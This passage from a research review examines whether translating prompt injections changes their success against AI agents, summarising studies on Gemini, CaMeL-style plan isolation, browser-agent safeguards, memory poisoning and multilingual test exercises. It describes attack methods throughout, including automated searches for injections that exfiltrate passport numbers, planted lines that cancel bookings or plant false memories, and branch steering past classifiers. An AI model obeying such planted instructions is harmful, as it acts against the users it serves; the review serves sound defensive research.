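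Nawal and colleagues also translated only the fetched page and left the request in English. Harmful answers did not increase consistently, and on average they fell by 0.9 points in the small open models and 3.1 in the commercial ones. This test is closer to prompt injection, where the instruction sits in the fetched content, but the pages contained harmful information rather than commands to the agent.

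Elaborate attacks seem to lose more of their effect in translation than plain ones. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, tested two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters in English and 11 other languages. When a harmful request was wrapped in an elaborate cover story, refusals rose in several languages, by up to 41 points. The answers that did not refuse were also less harmful, with harmfulness scores of 51 and 55 out of 100 for the two models, compared with 73 for both in English.

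Al Sahili and colleagues think the models were worse at following the long role-play in other languages, not safer. A limit on answer length also cut off more of the non-English answers, which lowered their harm scores. With plain harmful questions, the Llama model refused less often in most other languages than in English, while the Qwen model's refusal rate changed little.

*IndicSafeEval* (2026) found that jailbreaks using persuasion succeeded about as often in English (66.2%) as in Hindi, Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, where the success rate averaged 66.0% and ranged from 58.6% to 72.3%. The most effective kind of persuasion varied by language. Misrepresentation worked best in English, while appeals to authority did particularly well in three of the other languages, so an attacker who simply translates the best English attack may miss a better one.

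### A change of language as a warning sign

A Korean comment under an English article could also stand out. A model might treat the change of language as a sign that the text does not come from the user, or a filter might flag the comment.

Little evidence supports this view. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attempts that used another language had one of the lowest success rates, but participants chose when to use one, so the language may not explain the low rate. In *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), injected attacks succeeded in 1 of 16 cases with Tamil prompts and 5 of 16 with English ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. By contrast, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) placed English attack text in documents written in 20 other languages, and its strongest method still succeeded 66% to 99.5% of the time,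 depending on the model.

The language mismatch did not protect those models. But English passages are common in documents in other languages, so a passage in another language might look stranger in an English document. A filter that flagged every change of language would also raise false alarms on ordinary pages with quotations or reviews in other languages.

### Google's translation test

Shi and colleagues tested translated injections on an undefended version of Gemini 2.0. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction for the model to send the attacker a passport number from earlier in the conversation. The attack succeeds only if the model calls the email tool with the attacker's address and the correct number.

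Shi and colleagues used an automated search to find effective wordings. One model proposed instructions, a program scored how close Gemini came to the desired action, and the search continued from the most promising attempts. The best instructions worked nearly every time in almost all settings. The researchers then translated the English instructions for stealing passport numbers into German, Spanish, French and Chinese.

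Translation lowered the success rate of 74% of the instructions, and was especially likely to do so for the strongest ones. Some weak instructions became more successful, especially in Chinese. Shi and colleagues call this a baseline and state that they did not study other languages systematically. Each search produced fewer than 20 instructions, so the result is based on few texts.

The result appears to directly support the view that translation weakens attacks, though poor comprehension is an unlikely cause because all four languages are major ones with plenty of training text. A better explanation is that the search had tuned each instruction to work on Gemini in English, and translation replaced that wording. Shi and colleagues expect many injected instructions to be fragile, so that small changes in phrasing can weaken them.

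They tested paraphrasing as a defence for this reason, and it was only marginally successful. This is weak evidence that rewording does little harm to an attack, because they judged the defence by the best instruction that survived it, and paraphrasing could have weakened many others. The translation figure instead counts how many instructions lost effectiveness. A fair comparison would paraphrase the same instructions in English and count how many lose effectiveness.

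### Regression to the mean

Strong instructions can score lower and weak ones higher in another language even if the language has no effect. When a score is unusually high or low partly by chance, the next score tends to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose an injected instruction has either a lucky wording, which works 80% of the time, or an unlucky one, which works 20% of the time. Both kinds are equally common in every language, so a random wording works 50% of the time on average. A search in English keeps eight instructions, six lucky and two unlucky. A translator who does not know which wordings suit the model then gives each one a new random wording.

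| Instructions | Average success in English | Expected average after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Six lucky ones | 80% | 50% |
| Two unlucky ones | 20% | 50% |
| All eight | 65% | 50% |

On average, three of the six lucky instructions become unlucky, and one of the two unlucky ones becomes lucky. So three of the four that change (75%) get worse, even though the language makes no difference in this example. More get worse than better because the search had kept mostly lucky wordings. The numbers are chosen to resemble Google's result.

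Random measurement error probably mattered little in the real test. Shi and colleagues scored the English instructions on 500 conversations, and with that many, chance seldom moves a rate by more than about four percentage points. Most of the luck came from how well a particular wording happened to suit the model. An instruction that already works nearly every time also has almost no room to improve.

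None of this rules out an effect of language, which would also make many attacks less effective after translation. To separate the explanations, researchers could search for new attacks in each language with the same number of attempts and compare the best results. They could also find attacks in Spanish and translate them into English. If those attacks also became less effective, the change of wording would be the more likely cause.

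Another experiment by Shi and colleagues shows that reusing old attacks can be misleading. They tried instructions tuned against Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But when they ran a new search against Gemini 2.5, the best instruction succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario. They write that without the new search they would have overestimated the model's robustness. Translated instructions are similar, because the search tuned the originals for different conditions.

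The translation test suggests only that running a strong English attack through a translator will probably weaken it. It is still unclear whether an attacker who works in the other language from the start would do worse than one who works in English.

### Harmful tasks in seven languages

*Helpful to a Fault* partly avoids this problem, because its simulated attacker adapts to the agent's replies in the language of the conversation. One model plans a harmful task, and another plays the user and changes its requests when the agent refuses or makes a mistake. The test used 176 prompts based on 44 harmful behaviours.

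The small differences from English described earlier, for Qwen3-Next and Gemini 3 Flash in French, Hindi and Telugu, came from runs with up to five plans per prompt, written in English. Writing the plans in the language of the attack changed the scores by no more than 2.2 points, so the English plans do not seem to have hidden a large effect of the attack's language.

The full test allowed ten plans and added three languages (Chinese, Ukrainian and Urdu) and a third agent (GPT-5.1). The task score measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out. An attack counts as complete if the agent finished every step of a plan. All figures are percentages, and the averages come from the published results for each language.

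| Agent | Task score, English | Task score, average of the other six | Attacks completed, English | Attacks completed, average of the other six | Completed in at least one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 72.6 | 75.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.8 | 37.2 | 44.3 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 | 64.3 | 81.8 |

These results are better evidence that another language adds little to the attack than that it weakens it. English had the second-lowest task score of the seven languages for all three agents, but the differences are small compared with the margins of error. Urdu and Telugu, the languages with the least text, did not stand out as the most dangerous.

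*Helpful to a Fault* also compared languages by how likely the next plan was to succeed when all earlier ones had failed. Five of the 18 comparisons with English showed a clear difference. Success was less likely than in English in two, both for Qwen3-Next, and more likely in three, all for Gemini 3 Flash. The conversations suggest that Qwen3-Next often called the tools but used them imperfectly, so the attacker did not get the intended result. This is a mild form of the protection that the comprehension argument predicts.

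The last column of the table shows that an attacker who can try all seven languages succeeds more often than one who uses only one. But switching languages also gives the attacker more attempts. Making the same number of attempts in English would probably produce some of the increase, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

In all of these attacks, the user asks for harm, so only part of the result applies to injected instructions, probably the part about ability. On harmless versions of the tasks, the three agents scored only 0.5 to 3.0 points lower in Telugu than in English, even though Telugu attack messages took about five times as many tokens. An agent that can carry out a user's request in Telugu can probably carry out an instruction it finds on a page, so poor comprehension offers these agents little protection in Telugu.

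The part about resistance may not apply to prompt injection, because an agent can refuse a harmful request without recognising where the text came from. Similar scores on harmful tasks therefore don't show whether agents are worse at recognising a text's source in Telugu. *Helpful to a Fault* also did not test languages as scarce in training data as Amharic or Khmer, in which an agent might still fail to understand the attack.

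## The view that limits on the agent's actions matter more than language

Hard limits on an agent's actions apply whatever language a text is in, while safety training and filters have to interpret the text. On this view, developers should therefore put most of their effort into hard limits, and whether Korean attacks work better than English ones matters much less.

A hard limit adds a third factor to the formula from the previous section:

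attack success = P(agent can carry out the instruction) × P(agent does not resist, given that it can) × L

L is 1 if the code permits the action and 0 if the code blocks it. The first two factors vary with the language, but L does not. If an attack works 10% of the time in English and 50% of the time in another language, blocking the action brings both rates to zero.

Limits are also easier to test than filters. A developer who relies on a filter needs evidence that it works in each language. A rule that restricts email to the user's contacts does not need to be tested language by language, and it covers ciphers and wordings that nobody has tried yet.

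OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar argument without mentioning language. Real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people with a plausible story. Filters usually miss well-developed attacks of this kind, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software caps the refunds.

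### How CaMeL separates the plan from the text

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a detailed design of this kind, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). An ordinary agent receives commands and page text in one sequence. CaMeL divides the work between two models, and the one that chooses the actions never sees the page. It works as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program containing every tool call the task may need, including alternatives such as "if the first hotel is full, try the second".
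2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model does not see what they return.
3. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. The interpreter stores this model's answer as a value in the program.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a set of rules and allows or denies the call.

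*CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes a successor to CaMeL, explains why the tags are necessary. Separating the two models protects the choice of actions, but an attacker could still influence the data those actions use. A rule can, for example, stop the agent from emailing text from a private file to someone with no right to read it.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use the term "control-flow integrity" for the protection of the plan. Untrusted text can affect which of the planned alternatives the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a related theorem for a formal model of such systems. If a system labels data as untrusted, no change to that data, including translation, can change any value the system treats as trusted.

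### A planted sentence in a newsletter

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up Thursday's meeting time in a gardening club's newsletter and add it to the calendar. A prankster has added a sentence to the newsletter, asking AI assistants to email a poem to all the user's contacts.

| Step | What the planted sentence can change |
|---|---|
| The planning model writes the program from the user's request | Nothing, because no model has read the newsletter yet |
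| The interpreter fetches the newsletter | Nothing |
| The quarantined model looks for the meeting time | The answer it returns |
| The interpreter checks the rules and creates the calendar entry | The time in the entry |

The program contains no step that sends email. Even if the quarantined model follows the prankster's instruction, it can only return text, which the interpreter treats as the meeting time. If the program accepts only a time of day, a poem will cause an error. This holds whether the planted sentence is in English, Korean or Morse code.

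An ordinary agent would read the newsletter and then decide what to do next, with the planted sentence still in its input. Whether it sent the poem would depend on its training, which might work better in English than in Korean.

CaMeL gives the same protection against added steps in every language, but it may be less useful in some. The planning model still has to interpret the user's request correctly, and the quarantined model has to find the right time in the newsletter. Caciolai and colleagues found that agents complete fewer tasks outside English, and CaMeL does not narrow that gap.

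### Attack rates with CaMeL

Several groups have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with planted instructions. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, a result consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%. CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the comparison, which may have affected CaMeL's score.

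Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences on five models with attacks that adapted to each defence. One filter stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28% of the adaptive attacks succeed. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues explain that rewording an injected instruction makes no difference to CaMeL as long as its rules are correct. Translation is a form of rewording, so it should make no difference either, but this is an inference from CaMeL's design, as the tests did not compare languages.

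Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents, in which one agent passes parts of a task to others. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models, with CaMeL's rules about data switched off so that only the fixed plan protected the agents. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
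| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

In each of the few attacks that got past CaMeL, one agent put text from a web page or database into its instructions to the next agent, whose planning model then treated the text as a request from its user. The attacker's wording, including the language it was written in, could then influence the plan again. The researchers' successor design, multi-CaMeL, prevents this by passing untrusted values separately, so the next planning model does not receive them.

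The two strongest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL, so the test shows little about how much protection CaMeL adds for them. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 may have resisted every attack because of which attacks the benchmark includes, and that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in larger tests.

The guarantee also depends on correct software. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value labelled as trusted even when an untrusted condition has influenced it. Multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter and inherits the flaw.

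### What browser makers rely on

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes the defences of Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI trained a model to find attacks on the agent, including one that made the agent send a resignation letter in the user's name. It then trained the agent to resist those attacks and used them to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and says the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. At that stage, its account emphasised trained resistance more than hard limits. Such resistance may have gaps in some languages. Antipov (2026), in *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?*, reported that a hidden command in Hebrew had fooled Atlas and other AI browsers.

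OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*). It is moving some of the agent features to its desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). By October 2026, ChatGPT could send messages and fill in forms in a user's open Chrome tabs, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026).

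OpenAI's 2026 statements give hard limits a larger role. One of them, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, describes a check on web addresses. An attacker can steal data by getting an agent to open an address that contains it, since the site's owner can read the address in the server's logs. Before the agent opens an address automatically, the system checks whether a separate index of the public web already contains that address. If not, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. The check compares addresses, so it doesn't depend on the language of the page.

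In Google's Chrome, a model reads the page and proposes actions, and a second model approves or rejects each one. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the second model receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered page content, so planted text cannot reach it directly. Chrome also restricts which sites the agent may use. A component that does not receive page content decides which sites are relevant to the task, and the browser enforces the decision. The first version tracked only sites where the agent could both read and act, and did not yet include a planned separate list of read-only sites. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) names the second model, the limits on sites and human approval of important steps as the three main parts of Chrome's protection. Google's design is partly inspired by CaMeL, but Chrome's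 planning model still reads the page.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists these safeguards: safety training, a classifier for incoming content, a classifier for the agent's actions, blocked sites, and confirmations for some high-risk actions. Administrators can also limit the agent to an approved list of sites.

| Company | A model makes the judgement | Code enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
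| OpenAI | Trained resistance to injections | Check on web addresses; optional Lockdown Mode |
| Google | Trained resistance; page classifier; approval of each action | List of sensitive sites; limits on addresses the model generates; access only to selected sites |
| Anthropic | Trained resistance; classifiers for content and actions | Blocked sites; approved lists set by administrators |

All three companies use both kinds of protection, but their reported results suggest that much of the protection comes from models. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser extension with Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards, mainly better classifiers and a better response when they detect an attack.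 Its current help page gives a rate below 0.08% in internal tests, though these tests may differ from the earlier ones. Neither page breaks the figures down by language. Protection in current products therefore still depends heavily on safeguards that may work better in some languages than in others.

### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle

The most common objection to strict limits is that they make agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two.

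Most failures occurred because the program could not change when the agent received new information. If a search returns nothing, an ordinary agent can try something else, but CaMeL can do so only if the planning model wrote a fallback into the program. In some cases, an agent returned data for a different period or machine than the user had named, and the program continued with the wrong data.

Some requests let a page determine the agent's actions, such as "do everything on the to-do list at this address". CaMeL cannot plan the steps without reading the list, and reading it would expose the planning model to anything else on the page. These requests are also the riskiest for an ordinary agent. In tests of GPT-4o-mini without a defence, Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on such requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on two more specific kinds of request. OpenAI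 advises users to avoid broad requests, such as asking an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed.

Planning is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planning model has to anticipate pop-ups, layouts and failed clicks. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, built a version of CaMeL for these agents. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL on AgentDojo. With five attempts allowed per task, the protected system completed 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection, which is the reported 57% of normal performance. On the first attempt, it completed 31, or 28%.

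Supporters of strict limits can reply that the limits reduce task completion less as planning models improve, which the results from Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest. In tests by Ma and colleagues, two less restrictive systems, Progent and ROPE, also lowered task completion by at most 7 points. Attacks on them succeeded no more than 11% of the time, even for the vaguest requests.

Users can also turn on strict limits only when they need them. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request can carry data to an attacker. The setting also turns off features including agent mode, the research feature and file downloads. OpenAI says most users do not need it. It protects against data theft whatever language the injected instructions are in, but someone who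 wants an agent to book a hotel cannot use it.

### False summaries and wrong values

An attack can also do harm without the agent taking any forbidden action. Suppose the user asks only for a summary of the gardening newsletter, and the planted sentence is an instruction to say in the summary that Thursday's meeting is off. The agent fetches the newsletter, summarises it and shows the result. Each step is part of the plan, so L is 1, and the attack's success depends on whether the model that writes the summary follows the instruction. The attack may work better in Korean if the model's safety training works less well in that language.

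Supporters of this view reply that a false summary does less damage because it cannot send email or delete files by itself. A system can also mark the summary as untrusted and keep it out of later decisions. But the user may still act on it and miss the meeting, especially if they cannot read the newsletter to check.

The same problem arises when an allowed action uses wrong values. In the newsletter example, the planted sentence could not make the agent send an email, but it might still change the time in the calendar. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the amount and the recipient may both come from the bill. In an example by Garby and colleagues, an injected instruction cannot change the subject or body of a reply, but the quarantined model still takes the recipient's address from the untrusted email.

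Rules about data can prevent some of this, for instance by allowing payments only to known recipients. Narrow formats also help, because if the program accepts only one of four dates, an attacker can cause only one of three wrong answers, whereas free text can contain a whole message. Within those limits, the result still depends on how well the quarantined model reads the language and resists instructions written in it. CaMeL's near-zero attack rates do not measure how often it returns wrong values in other languages.

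Rules are harder to write for agents that use a screen. A call to an email tool has a clear meaning, but the same click can log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement could imitate a cookie notice, so that the agent's planned step for closing such notices led it to another site, an attack they call branch steering. As defenses, they tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to check the result, but attacks could get past both.

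### Confirmation requests that the user cannot read

Many products ask the user to confirm a risky action. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it may show the user the information and ask for approval. This works only if the user can understand what they are approving.

For example, someone who reads only Polish might ask an agent to write to a guesthouse in Korea about breakfast. A sentence planted in a review on the guesthouse's page leads the agent to add a line cancelling the booking. The agent is allowed to send messages, and the recipient is correct. When asked to confirm the message, the user sees Korean text and approves it, though they would probably have noticed the extra line in Polish.

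This problem can arise with any language the user cannot read, even if the model handles that language perfectly and has strong safety training in it. It can also arise when the planted sentence is in English, if the message the user has to check is in Korean.

A translation next to the message would help, but if the agent writes the translation, the planted sentence may influence it too. A separate model that sees only the message would be safer, though it could still make mistakes. For payments, code could show the recipient, amount and date in the user's language. Free text is harder to handle this way because no fixed set of fields covers everything a message might contain.

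Language could also affect whether the user sees a confirmation request. Parker writes that Chrome always asks before the agent visits sites on a fixed list, such as those involving banking or medical information, but that the agent "will try to pause" before sending a message or completing a purchase. That pause depends at least partly on a model recognising that the action is important.

Asking more often is not a complete solution, because OpenAI notes that frequent warnings can train people to click through them without thinking. That may be especially likely when they cannot read the text. Anthropic's side panel approves actions automatically by default, after a model screens each one for risk and hidden instructions. If an action looks unsafe, the model blocks it or asks the user. This reduces warnings but again relies on a model to recognise malicious text, possibly in a language in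 which it has had little safety training. Users can switch to manual approval and review every action, but the Polish speaker would then have to check the Korean message.

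## Which text is in the other language, and what the tests can show

An agent under attack reads the user's request, the surrounding page and the injected instruction. Studies differ in which of these they translate, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. For example, a study may find almost no effect of language when only the instruction is translated, even if another finds a large effect when all three are.

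*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which government AI institutes translated whole scenarios into eight languages and ran agents on them. In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) hid an instruction in scientific papers and translated only that instruction.

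| Study | User's request | Surrounding text | Injected instruction | What a gap between languages can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | English | English | Four languages | Whether finished English attacks survive translation |
| Theocharopoulos and colleagues | English | English | Japanese, Chinese, Arabic | The same, for one small model |
| *MAPS* | Unclear | English system prompt and tools | Very probably 11 languages | Mostly whether an English-language agent obeys attacks in other languages |
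| *Hidden in Memory* | English | 20 languages | English | Whether the document's language matters |
| *Visible Reasoning* | English, Tamil, Tanglish | Same as the request | Same as the request | Whether the language of the whole situation matters |
| Seah and colleagues | Eight languages | Same as the request | Same as the request | The same, for agents with tools |

None of the six studies translated only the user's request, so they cannot show whether an agent protects a Polish speaker less well than an English speaker when both ask about the same page.

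### Different gaps from the same agent

The invented rates below show how often one attack succeeds against one agent. For simplicity, the user's language makes no difference.

| | English instruction | Korean instruction |
|---|---|---|
| English page | 10% | 12% |
| Korean page | 14% | 20% |

A study that translates only the instruction compares 10% with 12% and reports a gap of 2 points. One that translates only the page compares 10% with 14% and reports 4 points, and one that translates everything compares 10% with 20% and reports 10 points. All three would be correct, but only the 2-point gap isolates the effect of the instruction's language, and only on English pages. On a Korean page, switching the instruction to Korean adds 6 points.

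### What a benchmark for planted instructions contains

Benchmarks for indirect prompt injection share a basic design. The agent gets a harmless task, such as summarising a file, and a set of tools. One tool returns text containing a planted instruction, for example to send money or private data to a third party. The tester then checks whether the agent followed the instruction.

AgentDojo, InjecAgent and the indirect attacks in Agent Security Bench all work this way. All three were originally written in English, so results for other languages come mostly from translations.

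An agent test is harder to translate than a chatbot test, which consists mainly of questions. The agent also reads descriptions of its tools and the text they return, and it passes the tools values such as names and dates. If a translator changes a customer's name in the request but not in the simulated database, the agent will not find the customer, and the attack will fail for a reason unrelated to safety.

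The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. They followed the programming habits of each language community, so a Farsi or Telugu scenario still contained a lot of English. The Farsi, Hindi and Telugu teams left tool and variable names in English, and the Farsi team did the same with email addresses, web addresses and file names.

### Whole scenarios in eight languages

The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They released their first results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The tests covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Seah and colleagues do not name the two agents. Model A has closed weights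 and is larger than Model B, which has open weights.

Of the 156 tasks in each language, 38 contained a planted instruction: 13 fraud tasks from AgentDojo and 25 leak tasks from InjecAgent. The rest were mostly harmful requests from users. An agent passed an injection task if it ignored or refused the planted instruction. It failed if it carried out any part of that instruction or refused the user's harmless task, so the failure rate can be higher than the attack success rate.

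The table shows the percentage of injection tasks passed for each language with results for both kinds of task. The Kiswahili and Mandarin figures combine the results for fraud and leaks.

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | 79 | 32 |
| English | 66 | 8 |
| Hindi | 61 | 11 |
| Japanese | 58 | 13 |
| Telugu | 53 | 5 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 39 | 16 |

Model A did better in English than in four of the five other languages, while Model B did worse in English than in four of them. Mandarin was the worst language for one model and the second best for the other.

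With 38 tasks, chance alone can move a rate near 50% by about 16 percentage points in either direction. The results also differed by type of task. Model A passed all 13 fraud tasks in Kiswahili and only 4 in English, but it passed 17 of the 25 leak tasks in Kiswahili and 21 in English. The evidence for a real difference between the languages would be stronger if both types of task showed it in the same direction.

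The institutes ran each test once, and different teams graded most of the languages, so a gap between two languages could arise because one team graded more strictly, even if the agent behaved identically in both. Even for Model B in English, the Japanese team reports a 15% pass rate on the fraud injections and the Australian team reports 23%, a difference of one task.

The Canadian team found both agents harder to attack in Farsi than in English when the user's task was harmless. In Farsi, the agents more often failed to run tools. When they did start on something harmful, they often completed it in English but only part of it in Farsi. The team does not think the agents were more cautious in Farsi, and it expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. This fits the argument that poor comprehension temporarily protects an agent, although the tests did not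 separately measure whether the agents could follow the same instructions from a user.

Agents passed some tests for reasons that had little to do with safety in any language. When a tool returned a website or social media profile containing an instruction, the agents sometimes copied the instruction along as ordinary data. Seah and colleagues take this as a reason to design more realistic injections.

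### Eight scenarios in English, Tamil and Tanglish

*Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (August 2026) also translated the whole situation, but tested only one model, Sarvam-105B. Tanglish mixes Tamil and English, usually in Latin letters. The study's author checked every version by hand. A program counted only answers that exactly matched the attacker's target, so no judge had to interpret Tamil.

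The study also has a control that many others lack. The model gave the right answer in all 23 available responses when the prompts contained no attack, and it followed the attacker's instruction in 23 of 24 when that instruction came from a trusted part of the prompt. It is therefore unlikely that so few attacks in Tamil succeeded because the model failed to understand the language.

But the numbers are too small to rank the languages. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a small count. For k successes in n attempts, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

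(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Language | Successful attacks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 of 16 | 31% | 14% to 56% |
| Tamil | 1 of 16 | 6% | 1% to 28% |
| Tanglish | 5 of 15 | 33% | 15% to 58% |

The English and Tamil intervals overlap between 14% and 28%, so the same underlying rate could have produced both counts. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically clear, but Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts directly, gives a p-value of about 0.17. This means that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six if language made no difference.

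The 16 responses in each language are also not independent, which weakens the evidence further. They come from eight scenarios, each run once with the model's reasoning step and once without, so a scenario with an especially effective attack can count twice.

The study's own results show how easily such counts mislead. In the first four scenarios, attacks succeeded in 5 of 12 responses without reasoning and 1 of 11 with it, so reasoning seemed to help. That difference did not recur in four new scenarios, where attacks succeeded in 2 of 12 responses without reasoning and 3 of 12 with it. The author draws no conclusion about which language is safest.

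### English instructions in documents in other languages

*Hidden in Memory* (May 2026) changed only the language of the document. It studies assistants that store facts about a user and bring them up in later conversations. The attacker plants text in a document to make the assistant save a false fact, for instance that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. The false memory can influence a conversation weeks later, when the document is no longer present. The injection rate is the share of attempts in which the assistant saves a memory with the meaning the attacker intended.

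The multilingual test used 200 documents, ten in each of 20 languages, including Spanish, Japanese, Amharic, Burmese and Kirundi. Half the languages were low-resource. Nearly all the documents were BBC news articles.

The table compares these documents with the paper's English ones, using the paper's strongest attack. English results are for false memories about the user's preferences, beliefs and personal details. The "optimised prompt" is a set of instructions, refined by an automatic search, against saving memories from documents. The "marked text" defence combines a simpler warning with markers around the untrusted document. For both defences, the attacker adapted the attack text to the defended system. All figures are injection rates in percent.

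| Model | No defence, English | No defence, other | Optimised prompt, English | Optimised prompt, other | Marked text, English | Marked text, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 26.4 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 15.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
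| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 64.6 | 55.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 95.5 | 25.2 | 17.0 | 56.4 | 54.0 |

Without a defence, the document's language made almost no difference. The six models averaged 90.5% for English documents and 89.6% for the others. But four of the models were already at 95% or higher in English, which left little room for an increase.

A plain warning in the system prompt was a weak defence for several models. In the multilingual test, the original attack still succeeded 98.0% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 94.0% against DeepSeek, although its success rate fell to 16.5% against Sonnet and zero against Gemini. With the optimised prompt, the original attack's highest success rate was 7.5%, against Kimi, but the adapted attack raised the rate against Kimi to 55.5%.

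The document's language made the largest difference under the marked-text defence, where GPT-5.4 saved the false memory almost twice as often when the document was not in English. With 200 and 500 attempts, the 23-point difference is too large for chance to explain. But other languages did not consistently weaken the defences. Under the optimised prompt, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 15.2% of attempts when the document was in English and 4.5% when it was not.

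The two sets of documents also differ in type. The English set includes computer code, court rulings, patents and company reports, while the other set is nearly all news. A test that used the same articles in English and in translation would remove this difference. The paper describes the non-English documents as translations in one place and as articles from a multilingual collection of BBC news in another. It reports rates only for all 20 languages combined, so they do not show whether the results for Burmese were similar to those for Spanish.

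The result still matters to people who use agents in other languages, because an attacker does not have to know Sinhala to target readers of a Sinhala page. The experiment could not show whether a Sinhala instruction would work better or worse than the English one.

### Translated instructions in English papers

Theocharopoulos and colleagues kept the document in English and translated the instruction. The setting was peer review, in which experts assess papers for a conference. Some reviewers now hand part of this work to language models. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* quotes a news report that found hidden prompts, including requests for a positive review, in 17 papers with lead authors from 14 institutions.

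The experiment used 484 papers accepted by a leading machine learning conference. The researchers added an instruction to reject the paper and give it a low score, in white text at the bottom of each first page. They machine-translated the instruction from English into Japanese, Chinese and Arabic. A Llama 3 model small enough to run on a laptop then read the first 6,000 characters of each paper and gave a score out of ten and a decision.

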